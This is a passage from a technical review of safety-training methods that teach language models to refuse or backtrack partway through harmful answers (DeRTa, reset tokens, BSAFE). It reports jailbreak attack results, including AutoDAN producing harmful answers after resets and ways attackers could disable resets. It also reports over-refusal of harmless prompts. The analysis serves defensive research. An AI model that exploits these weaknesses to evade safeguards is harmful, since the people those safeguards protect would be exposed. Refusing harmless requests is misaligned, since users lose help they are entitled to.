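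Yuan and colleagues trained two sizes of Meta's LLaMA3 (8B and 70B) and two Mistral models (7B and 8x7B). In the main experiments, they started from base models so that earlier safety training could not affect the results. For comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary refusals.

When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the two small models in full, they applied 95% dropout to the "sorry" token. If this means that training randomly skipped 19 out of every 20 RTO targets, a 200-token answer would still supply about ten, and the method would not depend on covering every position.

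The researchers tested the large models with six attacks: CodeAttack, PAIR, JailbreakChat, SelfCipher, AutoDAN and CompletingAttack, their own text-completion setting. They used 200 harmful questions, or a fixed subset of 50 for PAIR and AutoDAN because those attacks take a lot of resources to run. Each harmful answer therefore changes the result by 2 percentage points in those two tests and by half a point in the others. The models always picked the most likely next token, and the researchers graded the answers by hand, which is rare in this field.

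### Results and ablations

On LLaMA3-70B, DeRTa cut the average ASR from 70.6% to 8.8%. Yuan and colleagues also tested each part of the loss separately.

| Training of LLaMA3-70B | CodeAttack | PAIR | JailbreakChat | SelfCipher | CompletingAttack | AutoDAN | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0% | 76.0% | 41.0% | 51.5% | 95.0% | 74.0% | 70.6% |
| Harmful prefix added | 88.0% | 78.0% | 35.5% | 21.5% | 25.0% | 36.0% | 47.3% |
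| RTO added | 28.0% | 36.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 12.0% | 14.6% |
| Both (DeRTa) | 21.5% | 24.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 8.8% |

RTO accounts for most of the improvement. Harmful prefixes alone work well in the text-completion setting but make no difference to CodeAttack or PAIR. Adding them to RTO lowers the average by another 6 points. Much of that drop comes from PAIR and AutoDAN, the two attacks with only 50 requests each.

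The paper also compares DeRTa with Qi and colleagues' safety recovery examples. In the text-completion setting, DeRTa's ASR is 4.0% and theirs is 25.0%. On CodeAttack the gap is much wider, at 21.5% against 88.0%. However, all six figures for the safety recovery examples match those in the "harmful prefix added" row of the table. The baseline therefore seems to be DeRTa without RTO, rather than the original recipe, which limits harmful prefixes to 100 tokens and uses ordinary refusals for half the examples. If so, the comparison isolates the effect of RTO but is weaker evidence of how the original recipe would have performed.

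Qi and colleagues' experiment left open whether safety recovery examples would work on a base model. In the harmful-prefix results, 3,000 such examples helped the LLaMA3-70B base model a good deal against some attacks but not at all against others.

DPO on the same safety data did much worse than DeRTa, lowering the average ASR only to 60.9% and leaving CodeAttack at 87.5%. Including harmful answers in the training data is evidently not enough. This would be expected if training can reduce the DPO loss mostly by changing the first token, whereas RTO has a separate target at each position.

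Another baseline, SoFA, trains models to prioritize safety instructions over the user's. It matched DeRTa on SelfCipher and did slightly better on AutoDAN, where it produced no harmful answers. But its ASR was 73.0% on CodeAttack and 91.0% in the text-completion setting. DeRTa's lead over the best other method is largest on CodeAttack, where the harm emerges late, which fits the argument about position bias.

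The paper reports that Mistral 8x7B's average attack success rate fell from 79.1% to 8.7% after retraining. Those averages exclude CodeAttack, on which the retrained model still gave harmful answers 32.0% of the time. Across all six attacks, the average fell from 77.1% to 12.6%, which is still a large drop.

The small models also improved, with Mistral-7B's average falling from 55.2% to 15.9% and LLaMA3-8B's from 57.3% to 9.6%. These averages probably exclude CodeAttack, since those for the two large models in the same comparison do.

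Although the safety training was in English, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed between 1.0% and 3.0% on 200 crime-related requests in each of five languages, including Chinese. Refusal therefore does not depend on the harmful text being in English.

### Later refusals or a stronger first refusal

The RTO sum starts at $t = 1$, where the harmful text is still empty, so it also trains the model to say "sorry" immediately after the request. A lower ASR therefore does not prove that the model has learned to refuse partway through a harmful answer, because DeRTa might just train first-token refusal more strongly.

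The first position gets about as much direct training as it does in ordinary safety training. Ordinary safety training and RTO each give one opening refusal per example, and the harmful-prefix part adds another only when $k$ is 0, which happens about once in 200 examples for a 200-token answer. But the same weights produce the model's predictions at every position, so raising the probability of "sorry" at 200 positions will probably raise it at the first one too, especially for requests unlike those in the training data.

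Yuan and colleagues recorded where refusal words appeared in safe answers. With ordinary training, 20% came after the start of the answer, compared with 50% to 55% with DeRTa and its variants. In models trained with RTO, 22.3% of responses had a refusal word beyond the 30th token.

These figures suggest that later refusals account for roughly two thirds of DeRTa's gain in safe answers, and more frequent opening refusals for the other third. With ordinary training, about 29% of LLaMA3-70B's answers were safe. If every safe answer was a refusal, about 24% of all answers opened with a refusal and about 6% refused later. With DeRTa, about 91% were safe, which on the same assumption gives between 41% and 46% for opening refusals and between 46% and 50% for later ones. The estimate is rough because some safe answers contain no refusal word, and because it combines an average over six attacks with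 shares that may weight the attacks differently.

A direct test would be to start the RTO sum a few tokens into the harmful answer and leave everything else unchanged. If the attack success rate stayed low, that would be due to training on the later positions.

A late refusal is not necessarily a recovery, because the model may not have written anything harmful before it. The normal grading could count an answer as safe even if it gave a few harmful steps before apologising, so Yuan and colleagues regraded the answers, counting any harmful step as a failure. The average attack success rate rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%, so in nearly every safe answer the model had refused before writing anything harmful. Some of these refusals came straight after a phrase such as "Sure, here are the steps:", and in CodeAttack the model could write a lot of harmless code first.

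This is better for users than recovery, because they receive nothing harmful, but the main results give little evidence of what DeRTa does after a long harmful passage. The six attacks work through the request and do not prefill a harmful answer. Yuan and colleagues also tried one prefilled opening, which apologised and then promised to answer anyway, and the model stayed safe on every request. They describe this as a simulated adaptive attack, but the text was fixed rather than optimised against this model, and they do not claim to have eliminated the risk.

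The training data also has few answers that turn harmful partway through, since its harmful answers are usually harmful from the start. Lyu and colleagues found that training on harmful openings only partly protected a model when the harm began later, after some safe text. DeRTa's result on CodeAttack suggests that RTO transfers better to such cases, but DeRTa still failed on 21.5% of these attacks, one of its two highest failure rates on LLaMA3-70B.

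### How small chances add up over an answer

A model that can refuse at any token has many opportunities to stop a harmful answer, and just as many to interrupt a harmless one. As an illustration, assume that the model has the same chance $q$ of refusing at each token and that the positions are independent. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens runs to the end is then

$$P(\text{no refusal}) = (1-q)^n.$$

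If $q$, the chance of refusing at each token, is 2% in harmful answers, 13% of them still continue after 100 tokens, because $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$. Half have stopped by about the 34th token. A small chance of refusing at each position can therefore stop most harmful answers, although many will already have revealed some harmful information.

The same formula applies to false alarms on harmless requests. If the false alarm rate is 0.01% per token, the model interrupts about 10% of harmless 1,000-token answers, because $1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095$. Keeping that share below 1% would require a rate of about 0.001% per token, which is 2,000 times lower than the 2% assumed for harmful text.

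These sums apply when the software picks each token by a weighted random draw. If it always takes the most likely token, as in the main tests of DeRTa, a 2% chance of "sorry" never produces a refusal. Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling at several temperatures. In the text-completion setting, ASR fell from 4.0% without randomness to 2.0% at every higher temperature. The formula predicts a drop, but the difference is only four requests out of 200.

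A model's chances of stopping at different positions in an answer are not independent. If it fails to detect the harm at token 20, it will probably fail again at token 60 for the same reason, so some harmful answers will run to the end no matter how many chances the model has to stop. Mistaken refusals of harmless requests will also cluster, mostly on requests that contain alarming words.

The false alarm rate can change with the length of the opening. Zhang and colleagues measured refusals after harmless openings of different lengths. A baseline they call Deep Alignment gave more false alarms and became less stable as the openings grew longer.

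### The cost on harmless requests

Yuan and colleagues say that DeRTa improves safety "without compromising performance". They tested this on GSM8K, on the knowledge test MMLU, and on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows each score before and after DeRTa, along with the average ASR over all six attacks.

| Model | Average ASR | GSM8K | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8x7B | 77.1% → 12.6% | 55.0 → 55.8 | 63.0 → 63.6 | 92.0 → 91.7 |
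| LLaMA3-70B | 70.6% → 8.8% | 78.6 → 77.6 | 70.2 → 70.4 | 97.0 → 96.3 |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 34.9% → 2.2% | 91.6 → 89.0 | 78.4 → 77.6 | 97.8 → 94.3 |

The claim holds for the first two models, whose scores change by at most one point, but not for LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for helpfulness and safety. All three of that model's scores fell. Each test seems to have had 500 questions, so the drop on GSM8K is 13 questions and could be chance. The 3.5-point drop on AlpacaEval is harder to attribute to chance.

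Refusal training may not have caused all of this decline. The first two rows compare DeRTa with the same base model trained on ordinary refusals, but the last row compares it with Meta's released model, which had no further training. Almost any extra fine-tuning can make a carefully tuned model slightly worse. Still, most developers would probably apply the method to a finished chat model, and only the last row shows the effect of doing so. There, DeRTa also reduced the ASR from 80.5% to 5.5% on CodeAttack and from 90.0% to 5.5% in the text-completion setting.

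DeRTa has a much larger drawback, over-refusal, which none of these tests was designed to measure. XSTest is a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming wording, such as "How to kill a Python program?" LLaMA3-70B refused 18.8% of them after ordinary safety training and 64.0% after DeRTa. A sensible answer to these questions contains no harmful text, so the wording of the request must be triggering many of the refusals. This is another sign that DeRTa makes the model more inclined to refuse in general, not only after it has started to write something harmful.

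Yuan and colleagues then added 200 XSTest examples to the training data and tested on the rest. Over-refusal fell to 18.0%, slightly below its original level, while average ASR rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. They call this a minor decrease in safety, but it means 50% more harmful answers. The headline figure of 8.8% comes from a model that refuses most harmless questions of this kind, so 13.2% is the fairer figure for a model that people might want to use. That is still a very good result compared with 70.6% at about the same rate of over-refusal.

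It is less clear how well the repair would carry over to other harmless requests, because the added examples and the test questions came from the same collection. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested a related defence called Deep Refusal on Llama-3-8B. The trained model refused nearly half of XSTest's harmless prompts, even though its training data included examples from XSTest and a second over-refusal benchmark. In the same paper, W-DOOR raised over-refusal from 2% to 9% on Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller increase than DeRTa's, though on a different model.

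The word "sorry" may itself cause some false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the answers in safety data into the refusal statement and the reasons for it, and finds that the statements contribute to false refusals. Stock phrases encourage a model to react to superficial features of a request instead of its meaning. Training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals and only rarely made the models less safe. RTO does the opposite, training a single stock word at every position without giving any reasons.

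## Discarding a harmful start with a reset token

A model that has learned to refuse late can stop partway through a harmful answer, but the user still has whatever it has already written, such as the first two steps of a dangerous procedure. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) proposed deleting the harmful opening before the user receives the answer. The researchers, from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, gave an oral presentation of the paper at ICLR 2025. A different team wrote *Any-Depth Alignment*, whose first author is also called Zhang.

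### How a reset works

The method adds one special token, RESET, to the model's vocabulary. The model writes its answer as usual, but if it produces RESET, it begins a new answer from that point. When the model has finished, the software deletes RESET and all the text before it, so the user receives only the new answer. If the output contains no RESET, the user receives all of it. In the rare case that the model resets more than once, the user receives only the text after the last RESET.

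In one example from the paper, a user asks for a manifesto that urges union workers to protest violently. A model without reset training writes it. The model with reset training writes "Sure," then RESET, and then asks the user to explain the request "in a non-violent way", which is the only part the user sees.

The deleted text stays in the model's context while the model writes the new answer, which Zhang and colleagues say can help make that answer safer. The method also seems to depend on this. If the software erased the opening from the context too, a model that always picks the most likely token would start again from the same request and write the same harmful opening.

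*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) had already given language models a backspace token, which deletes the previous token and can be used any number of times. Zhang and colleagues say this design treats writing as a Markov decision process (a chain of choices, each of which changes the state of the text), which does not obviously fit standard methods such as RLHF. They therefore assume at most one reset per answer.

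### Recognising harm in a partial answer

Zhang and colleagues think models will probably always produce some harmful answers, because people can word a harmful request in a practically unlimited number of ways, while developers train on a fairly small set of safety examples, mostly in English. They cite two attacks on GPT-4. In one, attackers wrote requests in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. In the other, they translated requests into languages such as Zulu. GPT-4 had probably learned to understand such requests in pretraining, but its safety training did not cover them.

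The researchers therefore hypothesise that a model can judge safety more easily after writing part of the answer than from the request alone. This is plausible for a disguised request. An encoded question about explosives looks nothing like the harmful requests in the training data, but an answer that lists the ingredients in plain English does resemble harmful text in that data. Yuan and colleagues made much the same argument for late refusal.

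The hypothesis explains less when the request is plainly worded. In the manifesto example, the model reset after writing "Sure,", which contains no harm to recognise. The paper does not compare how well a model detects harm before and after it starts writing, or report where in the answer resets occur. Its results can show that reset training makes models safer, but not that the hypothesis explains why.

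### Training by imitation

Training begins with SFT. Each safety example has a request $x$, a safe answer $r$ and a harmful answer $h$, and the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,r,h)}\big[\log p_\theta(\text{RESET},\, r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,r)}\big[\log p_\theta(r \mid x)\big].$$

The part containing RESET trains the model to reset after the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer and then give the safe one. The rest is ordinary safety training. The harmful tokens are only context, as in Qi and colleagues' safety recovery examples.

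Apart from the new token, the main difference from safety recovery examples is the choice of $k$. Qi and colleagues drew it at random, so some of their openings stop before anything harmful appears, for example after "Step 1:". Zhang and colleagues instead try random cut-off points until Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, classifies the opening as unsafe. They want the model to reset as soon as the answer becomes unsafe, which saves tokens, but not before there is any sign of harm.

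The procedure is better at preventing resets that come too early than those that come too late. Suppose a 200-token answer becomes unsafe at token 20, and the classifier flags every longer opening too. If the program draws cut-off points uniformly, the one it keeps is equally likely to fall anywhere from token 20 to token 200, with an average of 110. This gives the model useful practice with long harmful openings, but the loss doesn't favour an early reset over a late one.

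### Preference pairs for and against resetting

After SFT, Zhang and colleagues apply DPO with two kinds of preference pair. They illustrate both with a user who asks where to hide cocaine at work.

| Purpose of the pair | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage a useful reset | "Maybe try hiding", RESET, then a refusal | "Maybe try hiding cocaine in your water bottle." |
| Discourage a needless reset | "I cannot help you smuggle drugs into a workplace." | "I cannot help", RESET, then the water-bottle advice |

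Both answers in a pair share an opening, so its probability cancels out of the DPO loss, as it does in Xu and colleagues' course-correction pairs. Let $\Delta(a \mid s)$ be the amount by which DPO has changed the log-probability of the ending $a$ after the request and the shared opening $s$. For a useful reset, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(\text{RESET}, r \mid h_{\le k}) - \Delta(h_{>k} \mid h_{\le k})]\big).$$

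This moves the model away from finishing the harmful answer and towards resetting.

For a needless reset after the first $j$ tokens of a safe answer, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(r_{>j} \mid r_{\le j}) - \Delta(\text{RESET}, h \mid r_{\le j})]\big).$$

These pairs have a loophole. The rejected ending consists of RESET followed by an entire harmful answer, and its log-probability is the sum of the two:

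$$\Delta(\text{RESET}, h \mid r_{\le j}) = \Delta(\text{RESET} \mid r_{\le j}) + \Delta(h \mid r_{\le j}, \text{RESET}).$$

Training can reduce this sum as intended, by making a reset less likely after a safe opening. It can also do so by making harmful text less likely after a reset, which doesn't discourage the needless reset. The harmful answer has many tokens and RESET is only one, so the sum can fall a lot without a reset becoming less likely. A rejected answer that resets and then gives another safe answer would prevent this, because its only fault would be the reset. Zhang and colleagues mention such pairs but leave them out for simplicity.

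### The experiment

The researchers trained two base models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. Like Yuan and colleagues, they avoided the chat versions to keep earlier safety training from affecting the results. For comparison, they trained the same base models on the same data without resets. We call these the ordinary models and the ones trained with resets the reset models.

The safety data came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of paired answers in which people marked the one they preferred. Sometimes the preferred answer is the harmful one, so the researchers checked every pair with Llama Guard 2 and kept only those with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. This removed about 90% of the data and left 1,367 pairs. They added 12,260 pairs of ordinary answers from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, so safety data made up a tenth of the total. An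 early trial with equal amounts of safety and ordinary data made the models much less helpful and not meaningfully safer.

The test set had 1,033 harmful requests from public benchmarks, with 520 from AdvBench, 313 from StrongREJECT, and 100 each from MaliciousInstructions and SimpleSafetyTests. The models always picked the most likely next token. The violation rate is the share of answers that Llama Guard 2 classified as unsafe.

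Llama Guard 2 therefore selected the training pairs, chose the harmful openings and graded the results. If it fails to detect some kind of harm, the models get no training against that harm and no penalty for it in the test. The ordinary models had the same filtered data, so much of this bias affects both groups equally. But only the reset models learned from openings that the classifier had picked, which could give them a small advantage when the same classifier grades the results. Grading with a different classifier, or grading a sample by hand, would show whether it did.

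### Results on ordinary harmful requests

Helpfulness scores in the table come from MT-Bench, the ten-point conversation test that Xu and colleagues also used.

| Model and training | Violations, ordinary | Violations, reset | Answers with a reset | MT-Bench, ordinary → reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, SFT only | 10.6% | 9.0% | 2.4% | 5.05 → 4.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SFT and DPO | 10.8% | 6.1% | 60.6% | 5.20 → 4.96 |
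| Llama-3-8B, SFT only | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% | 6.67 → 6.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT and DPO | 5.2% | 1.5% | 49.9% | 6.68 → 7.12 |

With both stages of training, the number of harmful answers fell from about 112 to 63 for Gemma and from 54 to 15 for Llama. The improvement was uneven across the benchmarks. Of the 39 harmful answers Llama avoided, 27 were on AdvBench. Most of Gemma's improvement was on StrongREJECT, but its violation rate on SimpleSafetyTests rose from 5% to 8%, a difference of only three requests.

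The abstract gives a different figure for Llama, a fall in the violation rate from 6.1% to 1.5%, and describes the model as four times safer. The results table lists 5.2% for the ordinary Llama model with the same two stages of training, which makes the reset model about three and a half times safer. The 6.1% is probably a mistake, since it is the Gemma reset model's violation rate. The version published in 2025 still has both figures.

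Zhang and colleagues conclude that resets do not make the models less useful. Llama's MT-Bench score rose by 0.44 and Gemma's fell by 0.24. Resetting probably did not make Llama better at conversation, so differences of this size may be mostly noise. The scores are consistent with little or no harm to usefulness.

### Too few resets, then too many

SFT alone achieved little because the models hardly ever reset. The Llama model reset on about two of the 1,033 requests, while giving about 50 harmful answers. It had learned how to reset, though, because in another test in the same paper, where the researchers prefilled a compliant opening, it did so 66.7% of the time. Its ASR in that test was 25.2%, compared with 85.6% for the ordinary model.

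One possible explanation is that the model had learned to reset after other models' text but not after its own. All the harmful openings in its training came from a fixed dataset, and its own harmful answers may read differently from those. This explanation gets some support from AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes flagged prefilled text but never flagged its own.

A simpler explanation is that the two tests involve different requests. Without prefilling, the model answers harmfully only when it fails to detect that a request is dangerous, and then it will probably fail to detect the harm in its answer too. Prefilling forces a compliant opening on every request, including the 95% or so that the model would have handled safely. The model can easily detect the danger in most of those, so it resets. Testing the model on its own harmful openings and on another model's openings to the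 same requests would distinguish between the two explanations.

After DPO, the Llama reset model had the opposite problem. It reset on 49.9% of the requests, almost ten times the rate at which the ordinary model gave harmful answers. Unless reset training made the model start far more harmful answers, most of these resets were unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the false alarms. In one of their examples, a user asks for a tutorial on fake news, and the model refuses with "I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Dave", adds a warning about identity theft, resets and refuses again in plainer words. This is what one would expect if the model had learned to write safe text after a reset but not when to avoid resetting, which the loophole in the preference pairs allowed.

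For a request that deserves a refusal, a needless reset only adds delay. The models virtually never reset in tests unrelated to safety. The paper does not test harmless requests with alarming wording, such as the XSTest questions that DeRTa often refused. On these, a mistaken reset should do less damage than a mistaken refusal by DeRTa, because the model gets another chance to answer. But the safety examples mostly teach the model to follow RESET with a cautious reply, so the second answer might often be a refusal anyway.

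### Repeated sampling

The results above come from models that always choose the most likely token. Commercial chatbots usually draw tokens at random, and a user who dislikes an answer can ask for another. Zhang and colleagues tested both random sampling and repeated requests at a temperature of 1, at which the software draws tokens according to the model's own probabilities.

| Harmful answers | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, reset | Llama, ordinary | Llama, reset |
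|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token each time | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| One random sample | 25.2% | 7.6% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| At least one in ten samples | over 80% | 39% | 66% | 16% |

Random sampling made the ordinary Llama model respond harmfully to 9 more requests in every 100, but the reset model to only about 1 more. This may be the paper's best evidence that models can recover from their own harmful openings. When a random draw produces a compliant opening, the reset model can still discard it. The model wrote that opening itself, so it cannot have detected it by a difference in style.

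The researchers also let the ordinary models answer twice and kept the safer answer, but these answers were still less safe than a single answer from the reset models.

If ten samples were independent, a 2.8% chance of harm in each would give a $1 - 0.972^{10}$, or 25%, chance of at least one harmful answer. The actual figure for Llama, the safer of the two models, is 16%, because harmful answers cluster on the same requests. Zhang and colleagues call the reset models "asymptotically" safer, meaning that their failure rate grows much more slowly with the number of tries. But ten tries are too few to show long-run behavior, and a determined user can easily make hundreds. The researchers themselves consider even the 16% rate far from what users expect.

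### Latency, throughput and wasted text

Because the discarded tokens take time to generate, users of the Llama reset model would wait an average of one second longer for the first token of their answer on the harmful test requests. About half of the answers contained a reset, so the delay in those answers averaged about two seconds. Throughput, the number of useful tokens per second, fell by about 12%. In ordinary conversations, the models reset so rarely that throughput was practically unchanged.

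These figures don't account for streaming, the common practice of showing an answer while the model is still writing it. Software that streams every token at once will show the harmful opening before the model resets. Because a reset can come at any point, the software can reliably hide the opening only by holding back the text until the answer is complete. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer would then appear after ten seconds instead of almost immediately. The paper's delay of one second measures when the model writes the first token that won't be discarded, but the software can't determine at that moment whether a later reset will discard it.

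Developers can make resets rarer without retraining the model. They apply a logit bias, a constant $b$ that the software adds to the model's raw score for RESET before it turns the scores into probabilities. If the probability of RESET was $q$, it becomes $q'$, where

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = e^{b}\,\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A bias of -5 divides the odds of a reset by about 148. In the experiment, this recovered most of the lost speed and left the model about as safe as before. Most of the resets that slowed the model therefore did little for safety, which again suggests many false alarms. A positive bias, which makes resets more likely, brought no further improvement.

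A reset also discards anything good the model has written. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* that a model might lose pages of correct code over one offensive comment, so they remove only the harmful passage. The objection is weaker when the whole request is harmful, as in all of Zhang and colleagues' safety tests, because the discarded answer would have had little legitimate value.

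### How much of the gain is prevention

Zhang and colleagues present resets as an alternative to prevention, which is training that makes models less likely to start harmful answers. Their experiment with logit bias suggests that reset training also has a considerable preventive effect.

The most negative bias tested, -20, divides the odds of a reset by about 485 million. A model that always picks the most likely token would then reset only if it had originally given RESET a probability hundreds of millions of times higher than any other token's. Resets should have almost disappeared, yet the violation rate only doubled, to roughly 3%, still well below the ordinary model's 5.2%. About three-fifths of the improvement (about 2.2 of 3.7 percentage points) remained when the model could hardly reset.

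The share is uncertain because it is calculated from about 54, 31 and 15 harmful answers and a rounded statement that the rate doubled. But the estimate makes it unlikely that resets produce most of the benefit on ordinary requests.

Some of the remaining improvement may still come from the model recovering by refusing partway through a harmful answer. The preference pairs for useful resets make the harmful continuation less likely after a harmful opening, whether or not RESET is available. When the bias rules out RESET, the next most likely token might begin an ordinary refusal, and the user would still see the harmful opening. Separating this recovery from prevention would require counting how often the model began a harmful answer.

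The balance between preventing a harmful start and recovering from one can be very different with other training. When Sel and colleagues blocked the backtracking tokens in their own model, its attack success rate rose from 1% to 18%. A model without the training had a rate of 24%, so only about a quarter of the benefit remained. They had trained their model with reinforcement learning on its own outputs, and it may have come to rely on deleting its mistakes. *Self-ReSET* (2026), which trains models to recover from unsafe reasoning, includes an example of prevention in which a trained model handles an adversarial request without any unsafe reasoning, though a single case is little evidence of how often that happens.

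### Resistance to attacks

For the attack tests, Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who has a copy of the model and knows about resets, but has to get the harmful answer from a company's service. The attacker cannot type RESET into the request or change the token's probability. The second restriction matters because many services let customers set logit biases, and a customer who could apply one to RESET could turn the defence off.

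The assumption also excludes the easiest attack on an open-weight model. People who run the model themselves control the software that deletes text, so they can block RESET or read the text before it. Any tendency to avoid harmful starts that the model learned in training would remain unless they removed it with further fine-tuning, which the paper leaves out of scope.

The researchers ran the GCG suffix attack and AutoDAN, which writes long role-play prompts, on 200 randomly chosen requests. The table compares models after both SFT and DPO. The reset rate is the share of the reset model's answers that contained a reset.

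| Attack | Llama ASR, ordinary → reset | Llama reset rate | Gemma ASR, ordinary → reset | Gemma reset rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 85.0% → 2.6% | 98.9% | 50.4% → 11.6% | 92.7% |
| GCG | 62.5% → 16.5% | 69.0% | 77.0% → 32.0% | 53.0% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% → 37.0% | 84.5% | 82.0% → 60.0% | 23.5% |

An attack that Zhang and colleagues designed to prevent resets succeeded 21.0% of the time against Llama and 27.5% against Gemma, about as often as GCG.

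The prefilling result is excellent but comes from an easy version of the attack. The prefilled text seems to have been a short promise to help, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help with that", with no harmful details. Qi and colleagues prefilled up to 40 tokens of actual harmful answers, so the two sets of results are not comparable. Harm that begins later could also be a harder test. In *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model with resets continued harmfully 45% of the time when the harm began partway through an answer, little better than the 52% of an ordinary chat model. But they attribute the reset method they tested to Qi and colleagues, so it may not be the method discussed here.

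GCG worked better than prefilling against both reset models. This puzzled the researchers, because GCG can fail to produce the compliant opening that prefilling inserts. They suggest that GCG's suffix, which usually looks like gibberish, is so unlike what the model saw in training that the model's safety behaviour suffers. The reset token did not remove this weakness, which the retrained model of Qi and colleagues also had.

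With SFT alone, the reset models reset in at most 7% of answers under the GCG and AutoDAN attacks, which succeeded nearly as often as they did against ordinary models.

### Harmful answers after a reset

AutoDAN worked against the two models in different ways. Gemma reset in only 23.5% of attempts, so it usually failed to detect the harm. Llama reset in 84.5% of attempts, yet the attack still succeeded 37.0% of the time, so Llama must often have reset and then given a harmful answer anyway.

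The published rates are enough to work out a minimum. Llama did not reset in 15.5% of attempts. Even if all of those produced harmful answers, the rest of the successes must have come after a reset:

$$37.0\% - (100\% - 84.5\%) = 21.5\%.$$

In at least 43 of the 200 attempts, or about a quarter of the 169 in which the model reset, the model discarded its first response and gave the user a harmful second one.

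Zhang and colleagues write that text after a reset is "almost always safe", and use this to justify allowing only one reset. Their figures for Llama on ordinary harmful requests support the claim: only 1.5% of answers were harmful and 49.9% contained a reset, so at most 3% of the resets can have led to a harmful answer. The claim is clearly false under AutoDAN, probably because the reset hides the model's first answer from the user but leaves the attacker's prompt, with its hundreds of tokens of role-play instructions, in the context for the second answer.

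The researchers reply, in a footnote about their own attack, that a company could also discard the second answer and return a fixed refusal whenever the model resets. Their published success rates do not include this safeguard, but with it AutoDAN could succeed against Llama at most 15.5% of the time. The safeguard would help Gemma much less, because at least 36.5% of AutoDAN attempts on that model produced a harmful answer without any reset.

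If a fixed refusal follows every RESET, the token acts as a built-in alarm, and the quality of the model's second answer no longer matters. This loses nothing on plainly dangerous requests, but every needless reset on a harmless request would give the user a refusal instead of a possibly useful second answer. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the models reset on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

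## Removing only the harmful passage

When a long, useful answer contains one harmful sentence, such as an offensive comment in a computer program, a refusal or a reset discards the useful text too. The model should instead delete only that sentence and continue.

Two papers by largely the same team, at Google and Virginia Tech, describe training models to make this kind of repair. In BSAFE, from March 2025, the model copies the harmful passage and writes a replacement. In Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback (RLBF), which Sel and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year, the model outputs only the number of tokens to delete.

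In the BSAFE paper, Sel and colleagues separate two safety problems. In the first, a malicious user wants dangerous knowledge that the model should withhold. In the second, the user means no harm, but random token sampling leads the model to write something toxic or biased. Most work on recovery deals with the first problem, where it is usually enough for the model to stop or start again.

### Copying and replacing a passage

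After writing a harmful passage, a BSAFE model emits a special backtrack token and copies the passage word for word to identify the text to remove. It then emits a replace token, writes a safe version and continues with the rest of the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how a good leader operates. The harmful passage is "He is smart and confident", and the replacement changes "He is" to "They are". BSAFE therefore covers much milder faults than the bomb-making instructions in most safety tests.

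Let $s$ be the safe text so far, $v$ the harmful passage (the violation), $u$ its replacement and $w$ the rest of the answer. In effect, the training loss is

$$L = -\log p_\theta(\text{backtrack},\, v,\, \text{replace},\, u,\, w \mid x, s, v).$$

The violation appears twice. The first occurrence is only context, as in safety recovery examples, so the model isn't trained to write it. The second is a copy of the first, and the model is trained to produce it. This is probably not very dangerous, since copying is easy for a language model and the copy always follows a backtrack token. But writing every harmful passage twice takes the model extra time.

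Each safety policy can have its own pair of tokens, such as one pair for racism and another for sexism. A developer can then apply a logit bias to a single policy's backtrack token to make that kind of correction more or less frequent. Sel and colleagues give the example of a medical researcher who needs answers that a policy against medical information would interrupt. The developer could switch off that policy for the researcher and keep the others, which is not possible with a single reset token. As with resets, this assumes that attackers cannot type the special tokens or change their probabilities.

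### BSAFE's results

Gemma 2 27B, a Google model larger than any the team trained, generated the training data. It wrote 128,000 questions with answers that began normally and turned harmful, along with a safe replacement for each harmful passage. Some answers contained several harmful passages.

To test the models, the researchers wrote 100 prefilled answers that begin helpfully and then start a toxic passage for the model to continue. They also prefilled answers to 300 HEx-PHI requests with harmful openings. Another Google model, Gemini 2.0, judged the results. The table shows the ASR for ordinary chat models, which the paper calls instruction-tuned, and for models with BSAFE training.

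| Model | Harm begins mid-answer, ordinary → BSAFE | HEx-PHI, ordinary → BSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58% → 6% | 63.7% → 5.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% → 9% | 61.0% → 5.7% |
| Llama 3 1B | 69% → 7% | 77.0% → 6.3% |
| Llama 3 3B | 66% → 7% | 71.3% → 6.0% |

The improvement is large and consistent across the models. On Gemma 2 9B, BSAFE also did far better than the reset baseline, at 9% against 45%. However, the mid-answer test has the same form as the training data, so it is about the most favourable test for BSAFE.

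The judging may also have widened the gap. The judge's instructions say that the text under review includes the prefilled part, and that an answer fails if it gives any harmful information, even if it then refuses to continue. An ordinary model cannot delete the attacker's toxic words, so if the judge counted them, the model could fail even if it refused immediately. One worked example in the instructions passes an answer that no longer contains its toxic opening, which only a model that can delete text could produce.

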